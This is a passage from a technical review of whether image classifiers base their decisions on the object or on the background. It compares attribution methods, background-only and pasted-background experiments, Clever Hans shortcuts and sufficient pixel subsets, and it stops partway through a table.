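The localisation error depends heavily on the attribution method, even for the same network. For ResNet-101, the errors of CAM and Grad-CAM differ by 16.5 points. This network ends with global average pooling, so the gradient of the class score with respect to feature map k is wₖ/N at every position. Grad-CAM at the last filter layer therefore gives the same map as CAM, except in cells with negative totals. Since the network and its decisions are the same, the gap must come from settings such as the layer or the cut-off. Localisation error is thus a poor measure of how much a network relies on the object.

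Mopuri and colleagues also compared maps with object outlines on Graz-2, a set of photographs of bicycles, cars and people. They chose the cut-off at which precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object) equals recall (the share of object pixels that the map highlights). At that cut-off, precision averaged 64.9% for CNN Fixations and 36.9% for gradient maps, so about a third of the pixels highlighted by CNN Fixations were background. Some of that background may come from the blurring that turns the separate points into a continuous map.

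### Relevance outside and inside the object box

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, measured the division between object and background directly. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Let zᵢⱼ be the activation of unit i multiplied by its weight to unit j, and let zⱼ be the sum of all such inputs to unit j. The basic rule is

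Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where R is a unit's relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and receives inputs of 6 and 2, it passes back 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except that in practice a small constant in the denominator, which prevents division by numbers close to zero, absorbs some relevance.

Bach and colleagues then calculated an outside-inside relevance ratio:

μ = (average relevance of pixels outside the box) / (average relevance of pixels inside the box)

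A low μ means the relevance is concentrated in the box. The study compared a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that describes an image by averaging statistics of many small patches. Both had to recognise the 20 object classes in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The CNN had a mean average precision (a score for how well a model ranks images of the right class above others) of 72.1%, against 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier.

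The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios. Its ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky accompany the object, and for indoor classes such as chairs and sofas. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, probably because all three appear in similar streets, so the street does not help tell them apart. The CNN's lowest ratios were for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors.

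Three classes show how the models differed:

| Class | Average precision, Fisher vectors (%) | Average precision, CNN (%) | Main relevance, Fisher vectors | Main relevance, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 | Water below the boat | Boat |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 | Copyright tag in the corner | Horse |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 | Wool, and some grass | Outline of the sheep |

Many of the horse photographs carried the same kind of copyright tag. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag from one photograph, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the CNN map hardly changed. The two models had nearly the same precision for horses, so accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal this difference.

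Both models classified the same photographs, so the position and size of the objects cannot explain why the CNN had lower ratios. But the resolution of the maps may explain part of the gap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) makes the same comparison and describes the Fisher vector maps as coarser, because the method spreads each patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels. So some relevance from a patch on the edge of the object will fall outside the box. This can't explain the relevance on the copyright tag, which was well away from the horse.

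Bach and colleagues conclude that CNNs base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Their ratio does not support such a strong claim because it compares averages per pixel, and a large background can have considerable total relevance even if each pixel has little. The boxes also contain some background, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge for aeroplanes photographed at an angle during take-off.

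### Foreground focus in newer networks

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, use a related measure:

foreground focus = (object's share of the importance) / (object's share of the area)

If an object covers a quarter of the photograph and receives half the importance, its foreground focus is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. An even spread of importance gives 1. In the same example, the average importance is 2 inside the object and 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 outside it, so Bach and colleagues' ratio of outside to inside would be one third.

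Nauen and colleagues calculated importance with Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph. They tested ResNets and two families of vision transformer, ViT and Swin. In each cell of the table, the first value is for a network trained on ImageNet and the second is for one trained on ForNet, a version of ImageNet in which the researchers cut out the objects and combined them with other backgrounds.

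| Model | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2 → 2.7 | 2.0 → 2.9 | 3.2 → 4.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 2.3 → 2.8 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| ViT-S | 1.2 → 2.3 | 1.2 → 2.1 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 → 2.4 | 1.1 → 2.1 | 1.7 → 2.7 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 → 1.6 | 1.1 → 1.3 | 1.3 → 2.6 |
| Swin-Ti | 0.9 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 2.5 → 4.8 |
| Swin-S | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.7 | 2.4 → 4.6 |

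The ResNets, the only CNNs in the comparison, had at least twice as much importance per pixel on the object as an even spread would give. The transformers trained on ImageNet were closer to even under Grad-CAM, and Swin-S had less importance per pixel on the object than an even spread would give. Integrated gradients gave the same Swin-S network 2.4 times the even level, so the two results cannot both describe how much the network relies on the object.

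The effect of ForNet training helps to decide between them. Nauen and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on objects with any background by its accuracy on objects with backgrounds from the same class. For Swin-S, ForNet training raised this ratio from 0.72 to 1.00, so the choice of background no longer affected its accuracy. A useful measure of foreground focus should have risen too. Foreground focus almost doubled when measured with integrated gradients, but fell slightly when measured with Grad-CAM. A later version of "ForAug" suggests that the Grad-CAM values are low because of how the method was adapted to Swin. The ResNets' accuracy became equally independent of the background, and all three measures rose.

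The way Nauen and colleagues chose object outlines may have raised the measured foreground focus. A segmentation program suggested several outlines for each object, and they used six trained classifiers to choose among them. They preferred outlines for which the classifiers recognised the object inside the outline but not from the background alone, and for which the object was close to 10% of the background's size. This tends to select the regions that classifiers rely on, which is also what foreground focus is supposed to measure.

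### Maps that depend too little on the model

Adebayo and colleagues used a second test, besides the one with random weights, to detect maps that trace edges regardless of what the network has learned. They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network learns nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

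Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation failed, as guided backpropagation had on its own. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Their map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, starting with the last. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

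The formula for integrated gradients explains why the bird remained visible:

value of pixel i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (average gradient at i on the path from r to x)

Here r is the reference image. The first factor does not depend on the network. With a black reference, a black pixel always gets zero, and a bright pixel can get a large value even from random gradients. A white bird in front of a dark hedge would therefore tend to have a high foreground focus in any network. This makes the ResNets' value of 3.2 hard to interpret without the same measurement for a network with random weights. The Grad-CAM value of 2.2 for ResNet-50 is lower but easier to defend.

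Passing the tests does not prove that a map is correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls passing them a necessary condition that even the simplest attribution method should satisfy. Researchers still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable, and obtained maps with little similarity to the originals. But a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Plain gradients passed both tests but were nonzero on Kim and colleagues' uninformative patch of noise. Saturated evidence causes the opposite error, a gradient of zero on pixels that the decision depends on.

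One response is to check the map by changing the photograph. Bach and colleagues replaced regions with random content, starting with the most relevant, and the Fisher vector score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This procedure was already the standard check of relevance maps for CNNs. It tests the map against the model's behaviour, but random order is a weak baseline. Ranking regions with an edge detector might also lower the score faster than random order, because areas such as empty sky would be replaced last.

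### Central objects and cut-offs

Localisation results also need a comparison with a program that ignores the photograph and always guesses a central box covering half the image. If the object's box is centred and has the same proportions as the guess, the guess counts as correct whenever the object's box covers at least 25% of the image. Many ImageNet objects are central and large, so this program would often succeed. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mopuri and colleagues include such a guess in their tables of localisation errors, so it is unclear how much of the reported accuracy depends on the network.

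Always guessing the center of the image cannot explain maps that move when the label changes. Mopuri and colleagues examined photographs in which VGG predicted an object that was present but was not the official label, such as a macaque or a loafer. Their maps highlighted the predicted object. Zhou and colleagues used the features of their modified GoogLeNet to classify human actions, and the map for "brushing teeth" highlighted the toothbrush rather than the person. These are selected examples, but they show that what a network has learned can determine where a map is bright.

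A box can fit the object perfectly even when much of the score comes from the background, because the cut-off removes weaker contributions. Suppose that a class activation map has 196 cells, of which 40 lie on the object and contribute 1 each. The other 156 contribute 0.19 each, just below the 20% cut-off. The box then fits the object exactly, but the background supplies 156 × 0.19 = 29.6 of a total score of 69.6, or about 43%. A box can also be wrong when all the evidence lies on the object. If only a dog's head is bright, for example, the predicted box is wrong if the head fills less than half of the box around the whole dog.

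Despite these problems, several kinds of evidence suggest that object pixels matter more, on average, than background pixels in CNNs trained on ImageNet or similar photographs. Zeiler and Fergus found this by covering parts of the image, and the maps that depend on the label show the same pattern. Grad-CAM, which passed both randomisation tests, still gives the ResNets a foreground focus above 2.

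Whether the object also has most of the total importance depends on its size. At a foreground focus of 2.2, an object that covers 10% of the image has only 22% of the importance, and it needs to cover about 23% of the image to have half. Russakovsky and colleagues report that objects in the average ImageNet class cover more than that, at 35.8% of the image, although their figure probably overstates the objects' area. On these numbers, the object would have most of the importance in a typical ImageNet photograph.

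## The case that background and scattered pixels carry much of the decision

Even if each object pixel matters more on average, the rest of the image may still contribute a lot. Researchers who emphasize this make two different claims. The first is that backgrounds predict labels and that classifiers use them. The second is that a classifier can reach its decision from a few scattered pixels that form no recognizable pattern, whether or not they lie on the object. A classifier that relies on the bamboo behind a panda would support the first claim, while one that can identify the panda from thirty isolated pixels of its fur would support only the second. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2023.

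### Training a network on backgrounds

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained one copy of AlexNet on whole ImageNet photographs, another on objects cropped out of their photographs, and a third on photographs with everything inside the human-drawn object boxes blacked out. For the third, they dropped training photographs in which the object took up more than half the frame, which left 289,031. They then tested each network on all three kinds of image. The table shows the percentage of images for which the top label was correct, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

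| Trained on | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2 | 50.7 | 3.8 |
| Objects | 33.4 | 60.8 | 1.4 |
| Backgrounds | 4.3 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

The network trained on backgrounds correctly identified the missing object in 14.4% of the test images. The test images included photographs in which the object had filled almost the whole frame, leaving very little background. The network was more accurate when the object was small. Some of its filters responded to general scenery, such as the outdoor views common to photographs of jetties, viaducts and space shuttles.

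Part of the 14.4% may come from the black rectangles rather than the scenery. Each rectangle shows the size, position and proportions of the missing object, and a long, thin rectangle suggests different classes from a square one. Zhu and colleagues could have measured this effect by training a network on the rectangles alone, but they did not.

They also compared AlexNet with people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. Volunteers who knew the classes spent about two minutes on each of 256 images. On backgrounds, their first guess was right 18.4% of the time, against 41.7% for AlexNet. On objects, the volunteers were right 81.3% of the time and AlexNet 75.3%. AlexNet had been trained on hundreds of thousands of partly blacked-out photographs, so the comparison shows how much can be learned from backgrounds rather than how people and networks normally classify images.

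A much smaller experiment gave an even more favourable result for backgrounds. *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) used 500 training images from ten classes. Networks reached 31.3% accuracy when trained on backgrounds alone, 28.7% when trained on objects against plain grey, and 47.4% when trained on the original images. Guessing would give 10%. With about 50 examples per class, a network may learn the typical colours of a setting more easily than the varied shapes of an object, so the result may not hold for larger datasets.

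### Networks trained on whole photographs

A network does not necessarily use a background that predicts the class. When Zhu and colleagues gave backgrounds to the AlexNet trained on whole photographs, its accuracy was only 3.8%, well above chance but about a quarter of the specialised network's. The background also added little once the object was available. Zhu and colleagues used the boxes to split each test image, sent the two parts to the object and background networks, and combined the class scores. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.8%.

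Taesiri and colleagues repeated the test with several existing networks, which they did not retrain. They blackened either the object or the background and recorded accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Whole photograph | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 42.4 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 4.9 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 6.2 |
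| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 67.5 | 9.7 |

AlexNet's result on backgrounds is close to that of Zhu and colleagues. Among the four CNNs, those that were more accurate on whole photographs were also more accurate on backgrounds, and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 was more accurate still. But hiding the object lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 70 points, compared with about eight for hiding the background.

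These figures may understate the role of the background, because the networks were not trained on photographs with large black areas. A black rectangle might look like an object, such as a television screen. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because images of an object surrounded by black are also unusual, and ResNet-50 still recognised 68.0% of them. *Noise or Signal* (2020) avoids the black areas by pasting objects onto other backgrounds.

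### Choosing the best zoom

Taesiri and colleagues also report a much higher figure for backgrounds. With the object blackened out, ViT-B/32, which is not a CNN, could correctly classify 45.23% of the ImageNet photographs "if optimal Zoom was used". The figure for ResNet-50, which is a CNN, is 36.0%.

As in their test of centre bias, they zoomed in and out around nine points and counted a photograph as correctly classified if the network gave the right label for at least one zoom. Picking out that zoom requires knowing the right label in advance. In normal use a classifier must give one answer, and on a single standard view ViT-B/32 was right for only 13.4% of the backgrounds.

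More attempts also give more chances of a lucky guess. Taesiri and colleagues started with 324 zooms and reduced them to the smallest set they could find that gave the same result on unaltered photographs, which for ViT-B/32 was 168 zooms. Someone who named 168 different classes at random would include the right one 16.8% of the time. A network doesn't guess in this way, since similar crops tend to get similar labels, but the number of attempts could still account for a large part of the 45%.

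The choice of labels also raises the figure, which is based on ReaL, a revised set of labels that can accept several answers for one photograph. If a photograph of a dog also shows a tennis ball, "tennis ball" may count as correct, and the ball can remain visible after the dog's box is blacked out. With the original ImageNet labels, the figure for ViT-B/32 is 39.7% rather than 45.2%, even though that test allowed more zooms.

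Taesiri and colleagues rightly call these values the maximum possible accuracy. They show that many backgrounds contain some view for which the network gives the right label, but not that the background decided the label of the whole photograph. With the same method, ViT-B/32 reaches an accuracy of 95.5% on objects alone and 98.8% on whole photographs, so Taesiri and colleagues infer that only about 3% of the photographs required the background.

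### Animals in unfamiliar places

Moving a camera to a new place changes the background without covering part of the image with a black rectangle. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera barely changes between photographs, and each place has its own mix of species. A network could therefore learn to recognise the place and guess the animals that usually appear there.

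The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. Beery and colleagues trained Inception v3 on photographs from ten places, taken on even days of the month. They tested it on photographs taken at the same places on odd days, and on photographs from nine new places. The region and the species stayed the same. To reduce the influence of the background, they also trained and tested a network on animals cropped out along their boxes. The table shows error rates in per cent:

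| Images | Familiar places | New places | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Cropped animals | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |

The error on whole photographs more than doubled at new places. The two sets of test images had a similar overall mix of species, so differences in how common each species was probably don't explain the increase.

Cropping halved the difference in points, which suggests that the background was responsible for part of it. But cropping also enlarges small animals and removes the need to locate them. The relative increase was greater for cropped animals (140%) than for whole photographs (115%), so something other than the wider scene must have contributed. A new place also changes the camera angle, the distance and often the lighting, and every box still contains some vegetation or ground. The experiment shows that classifiers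 depend on the conditions in which they were trained, but it doesn't measure how much of that dependence is on background pixels.

More photographs from the same places did little to help. Accuracy on cropped animals at new places was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Programs that only had to find the animals generalized better to new places than classifiers did. In a simpler example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial image-recognition service correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture but did worse with cows by the sea. For one seaside picture, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal".

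Researchers still use these photographs to test classifiers. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti in Africa to test how well a wildlife model performs when the continent changes.

### Copyright tags and Clever Hans

Around 1900, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now call a classifier "Clever Hans" if it gets the right answer from a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the object.

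The copyright tags on Pascal VOC's horse photographs are a standard example. The dataset's images were collected automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants of the Pascal VOC contest noticed the tags for many years. A classifier that relied on the tags would fail on a horse photograph without one, just as one that relied on water would fail on a sailing boat on a trailer.

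In Bach and colleagues' comparison, however, the Fisher vector model relied on the tag and the CNN apparently did not, although both had learned from the same photographs. A model therefore does not necessarily use every feature that predicts the label. But Carter and colleagues cite *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* as evidence that deep networks can also rely on source tags and on artificial padding around an image.

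### How to find a sufficient set of pixels

Carter and colleagues argue that CNNs can also reach confident decisions from pixels that, unlike a tag or a patch of water, mean nothing to a human viewer. They call this overinterpretation. Their evidence comes from sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident decision when an average value replaces all the other pixels.

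The original search, which hides one pixel at a time, is too slow for the 299-by-299 images that Inception v3 takes. The batched gradient version is much faster:

1. Start with a mask M that is 0 at every pixel, so nothing is hidden. The network receives y = x ⊙ (1 − M).
2. In one backward pass, calculate how the confidence f would change if each entry of M rose slightly.
3. Hide the 100 visible pixels with the highest values and place them on a stack.
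4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is hidden.
5. Take the batches off the stack, last one first, and restore them until the confidence reaches the threshold.

The value for pixel i in step 2 follows from the chain rule:

∂f/∂Mᵢ = −Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂yᵢₖ

where k runs over the three colours and pixel values are measured from the average. A positive value predicts that hiding the pixel would make the network more confident, so those pixels go first. The whole search takes about 900 backward passes per image.

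The final set passes the test by construction, but its pixels are not necessarily the most important ones. If a dog's face and tail would each be enough for the label, the search can discard the face and keep the tail. Carter and colleagues found that the pixels with the highest saliency were often among the first removed. The search is also designed to keep confidence high at every step, so it favours combinations of visible and hidden pixels to which this particular network responds strongly.

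### Accuracy on a few per cent of the pixels

CIFAR-10 images have only 1,024 pixels. For the three CNNs in the study, an average of 22 to 26 pixels was enough for 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept a fixed share of each image, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet, and set the other pixels to zero. They either chose the pixels by the search or picked them at random. In some tests they used the original network, which had learned from whole images. In others they trained a new network on the reduced images. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

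| Network | Whole images | Chosen pixels, original network | Random pixels, original network | Chosen pixels, new network | Random pixels, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
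| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the original networks lost almost no accuracy when 95% of the image was removed, and they were slightly more confident than before. On ImageNet, Inception v3 lost about three percentage points and ResNet-50 lost 31, so the effect there depends strongly on the network.

Carter and colleagues also ran the search on a vision transformer and on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Both produced similar-looking sets, although they show only examples for the transformer. Adjusting the CIFAR-10 networks so that their confidence matched their accuracy made the sets somewhat larger, but people still could not recognise anything in them.

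Set size seems to reflect how well a network classifies. Correctly classified images needed more pixels than misclassified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Groups of networks that averaged their scores needed more pixels and were more accurate than their individual members. Randomly deleting 20% of the pixels from every training and test image also made the sets larger. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy by one percentage point on ordinary images but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

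### Pixels along the border

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues mapped these pixels for 1,000 validation images and found that they clustered along the borders, whereas most objects are near the centre. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

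Their own tests on CIFAR-10 weaken this conclusion. For ResNet20, the original search produced a cluster along the bottom border because of how the program chose between equally good pixels. When it broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. For ResNet18, the batched gradient search gave sets with many pixels at the edges, unlike those from the original search on the same images. The position of the pixels therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and only the batched version was practical for ImageNet.

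Carter and colleagues reply that every set is sufficient no matter which algorithm found it, because they checked each one with the network. They are right, and this shows that border pixels can be enough. But if central pixels can also be enough, a sufficient border set is no reason to think the network depends on the border when it is given the whole photograph.

### People and other networks

To test whether the chosen pixels mean anything to people, Carter and colleagues showed four participants 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. Each participant saw every image with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of its pixels. Average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, compared with about 94% for people on whole images. At 5%, the participants did better than the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because blue pixels suggest the sky or the sea.

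Four people are enough to show a gap of this size, but they had no practice. The new networks in the table above were trained on thousands of labelled reduced images before their test. People with similar training might learn to use some of the same patterns.

Other networks also did poorly. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images from just 5% of their pixels, which were chosen using that network. From the same pixels, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights classified 25.8% correctly, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. If the pixels had shown a recognisable part of the object, networks trained on the same photographs should have done much better. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the data contain many different patterns that predict the labels, and that each network learns its own selection of them.

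### Retraining on the remaining pixels

A network may fail on images with most of their pixels missing because the useful information is gone or because the network never saw such images in training. Remove-and-retrain separates these explanations. The experimenter removes the same kind of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to evaluate attribution methods, and Carter and colleagues credit them with finding that sparse sets of pixels are enough for high accuracy.

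Given a random 10% of the pixels, the original Inception v3 classified less than 1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while a new network trained on such images reached 64.5%. The original network therefore failed mostly because such images were unfamiliar, not because the pixels held too little information. The same problem affects any occlusion test that hides a large area without retraining the network, including the tests on blackened objects and backgrounds.

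High accuracy on a random tenth of an image's pixels shows that photographs are highly redundant, not that networks rely on backgrounds. A tenth of a 299-by-299 image is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a complete 94-by-94 image. These pixels cover the object as well as its surroundings, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so a network can do without most individual pixels on the object or off it.

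Retraining has its own limitation, because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, and that network may use features the original ignored. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own experiments. Their ResNet18 networks trained on only the chosen pixels correctly classified 95.0% of images reduced to those pixels, but only 20.9% of whole CIFAR-10 images. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues' background network is limited evidence about ordinary classifiers.

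### Pixels that encode the answer

Chosen pixels raise a further problem that random pixels do not. The search uses a trained network's prediction for each image, including the test images, so the choice of pixels can reveal that prediction. If a search always kept pixels in the top row when its network predicted "cat" and pixels in the bottom row when it predicted "dog", a new network could learn to read the label from the pixels' positions, even if all of them were the same grey. It would then be as accurate as the network that guided the search and make the same mistakes.

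Carter and colleagues' results fit this pattern surprisingly well. They trained new networks on pixels that a different architecture had chosen, and concluded from the high accuracy that the pixels contain valid signals that do not depend on the model. The table sets out the same results, in per cent, by the network that chose the pixels:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet20 on those pixels | New ResNet18 on those pixels | New VGG16 on those pixels |
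|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The accuracy depends much more on which network selected the pixels than on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% on whole images but 94.9% on 5% of the pixels if ResNet18 selected them. ResNet18 falls to 92.5% on pixels selected by ResNet20. If the pixels were simply valid evidence about the object, it would be odd for a weaker network to do better with 5% of the image than with all of it. The selected pixels probably also carry information about ResNet18's predictions. A direct test would be to check whether networks trained on these pixels repeat ResNet18's mistakes on individual images.

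On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 scored 64.5% with random pixels and only seven points more with pixels chosen with the help of the original network. When the right label only had to be among the new network's five best guesses, random pixels did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7% for chosen pixels. We would also expect this result if the choice of pixels reveals the original network's top answer but preserves less of the photograph's other content.

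## Object against background when the two are separated

In most photographs, the object and the background indicate the same label, so researchers can't tell from a correct answer which of them the network used. They can separate the two by pasting an object onto a background from another class, or by damaging one region and leaving the other alone. In both tests, networks trained on ImageNet usually classify the image by its object, though they make more mistakes when the background doesn't match. A network can learn to classify by the background if the object and background always indicate the same label in its training photographs.

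### The construction of ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* introduced the ImageNet-9 dataset for this purpose in 2020. It groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training images and 450 test images for each. Every image has exactly one human-drawn bounding box. The classes are broad because too few ImageNet photographs have bounding boxes to support the original ones.

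They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that turns a rough selection into an outline. They then checked the test images by hand and discarded cut-outs that missed the object or kept a lot of the background. The same photographs appear in several edited versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
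| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class on the list |
| No-FG | Black, in the object's exact shape | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with background | Unchanged |

The researchers filled each box by tiling it with the largest strip of background outside the box. They avoided inpainting programs that learn from other photographs, because such a program might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Fatima and colleagues did use an inpainting program, so some of ConvNeXt-Base's correct guesses about their erased objects may reflect the filling rather than the original background.

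The main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges, on backgrounds with a filled-in box. They differ only in the class of the background, so most of the damage from editing cancels out when the two are compared.

### ResNet-50 with two kinds of training

The researchers tested a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another trained only on the nine broad classes. For the second, they used a larger training set that also included photographs without boxes. Accuracy is in per cent:

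| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only (Only-BG-T) | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Same-class background (Mixed-Same) | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Random-class background (Mixed-Rand) | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap, in points | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Both networks correctly classified about three-quarters of the objects on random backgrounds, so they relied mostly on the object. The nine-class network still got 71.2% right on Mixed-Next, where the background always belongs to a wrong class. If it had relied only on the background, its accuracy would have been close to zero. It correctly classified 84.1% of objects on black and 43.6% of backgrounds without their objects, compared with the 11.1% expected from guessing.

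Pasting an object onto a different background of the right class (the Mixed-Same images) lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 13.9 points. Changing the background's class as well lowered it by only another 6.0 points. Without the Mixed-Same images, the whole 19.9-point drop would have looked like reliance on the background's class.

It is unclear why the ImageNet network has the smaller gap, but one reason may be that telling 120 dog breeds apart requires using the dog itself, since backgrounds such as lawns are much the same for every breed. To test this, the researchers took 16 ImageNet classes from each broad class and trained networks to distinguish either all 144 classes or progressively larger groups of them. The gap was 13.3 points for the network with 144 classes, only 2.3 points smaller than for the network with the nine broad classes. Increasing the number of training images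 made no noticeable difference.

Scoring may explain part of the difference on background-only images. About 630 ImageNet classes do not belong to any of the nine groups. If an answer such as "lakeside" counts as an error, the ImageNet network is marked wrong even when it names the scene correctly, while the nine-class network can't give that answer.

A network can also be bad at classifying backgrounds and still depend on them. EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN trained on ImageNet, classified 11.9% of backgrounds correctly when they were shown alone, but its background gap was also 11.9 points, about twice that of ResNet-50. Accuracy on backgrounds alone therefore poorly predicts how much a wrong background interferes with recognising the object.

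### The 87.5% of objects that some background can fool

*Noise or Signal* also reports that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the collection made the network predict the background's class.

This test gives the background many chances to fool the network. If every test image from the other eight classes supplied one background, each object would face 3,600 of them. Suppose each background had a one-in-1,700 chance of fooling the network, independently of the others. About 88% of objects would then have at least one background that fooled it, even though almost every individual attempt would fail. Taesiri and colleagues' best-zoom test has the reverse problem, because it gives the network many chances to classify an image correctly.

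The attempts aren't independent, because some backgrounds work much better than others. The most effective insect background made a nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. Trying every insect background raised this to 66.6%. An adversary who could replace the whole background would therefore need only one good insect background to get most of the effect of the full collection.

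The 87.5% figure is based on the worst background for each object rather than a typical one, so it is consistent with an accuracy of 75.6% on random backgrounds. A network that usually classifies images by the object can therefore still misclassify an object on certain backgrounds.

### The 35% of images that need their background

*Noise or Signal* reports that about 35% of images require their background for a correct answer, which seems harder to reconcile with the importance of the object. An image belongs to this group if the network classifies the original correctly but fails when the same object appears on a random background.

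A classifier can need the right background and still depend more on the object. Suppose an animal contributes 5 to the score for "bird" and 4.5 to the score for "reptile". Its usual background adds 1 to "bird", so the classifier picks "bird" by 6 to 4.5. A different background adds 1 to "reptile" instead, so the classifier picks "reptile" by 5.5 to 5. Changing the background changes the label, even though the object supplied five-sixths of the original "bird" score.

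The 35% also comes from a relatively weak network, trained only on the smaller training set with boxes. Its accuracy fell 32.4 points, from 86.0% on original images to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. The loss is less than 35 points because the network classified some images correctly only after the background changed. The nine-class network trained on more data lost 20.7 points in the same comparison.

The weaker network lost 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the new background still belonged to the right class, so the background's class does not explain all of the loss. The network also did better with black backgrounds (63.2%) than with random ones (53.6%), so some of its failures on Mixed-Rand probably occurred because the new background misled it, rather than because the object alone was not enough.

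### Training with mismatched backgrounds

The researchers also trained networks on the edited images. The table shows the accuracy of three of them in per cent:

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
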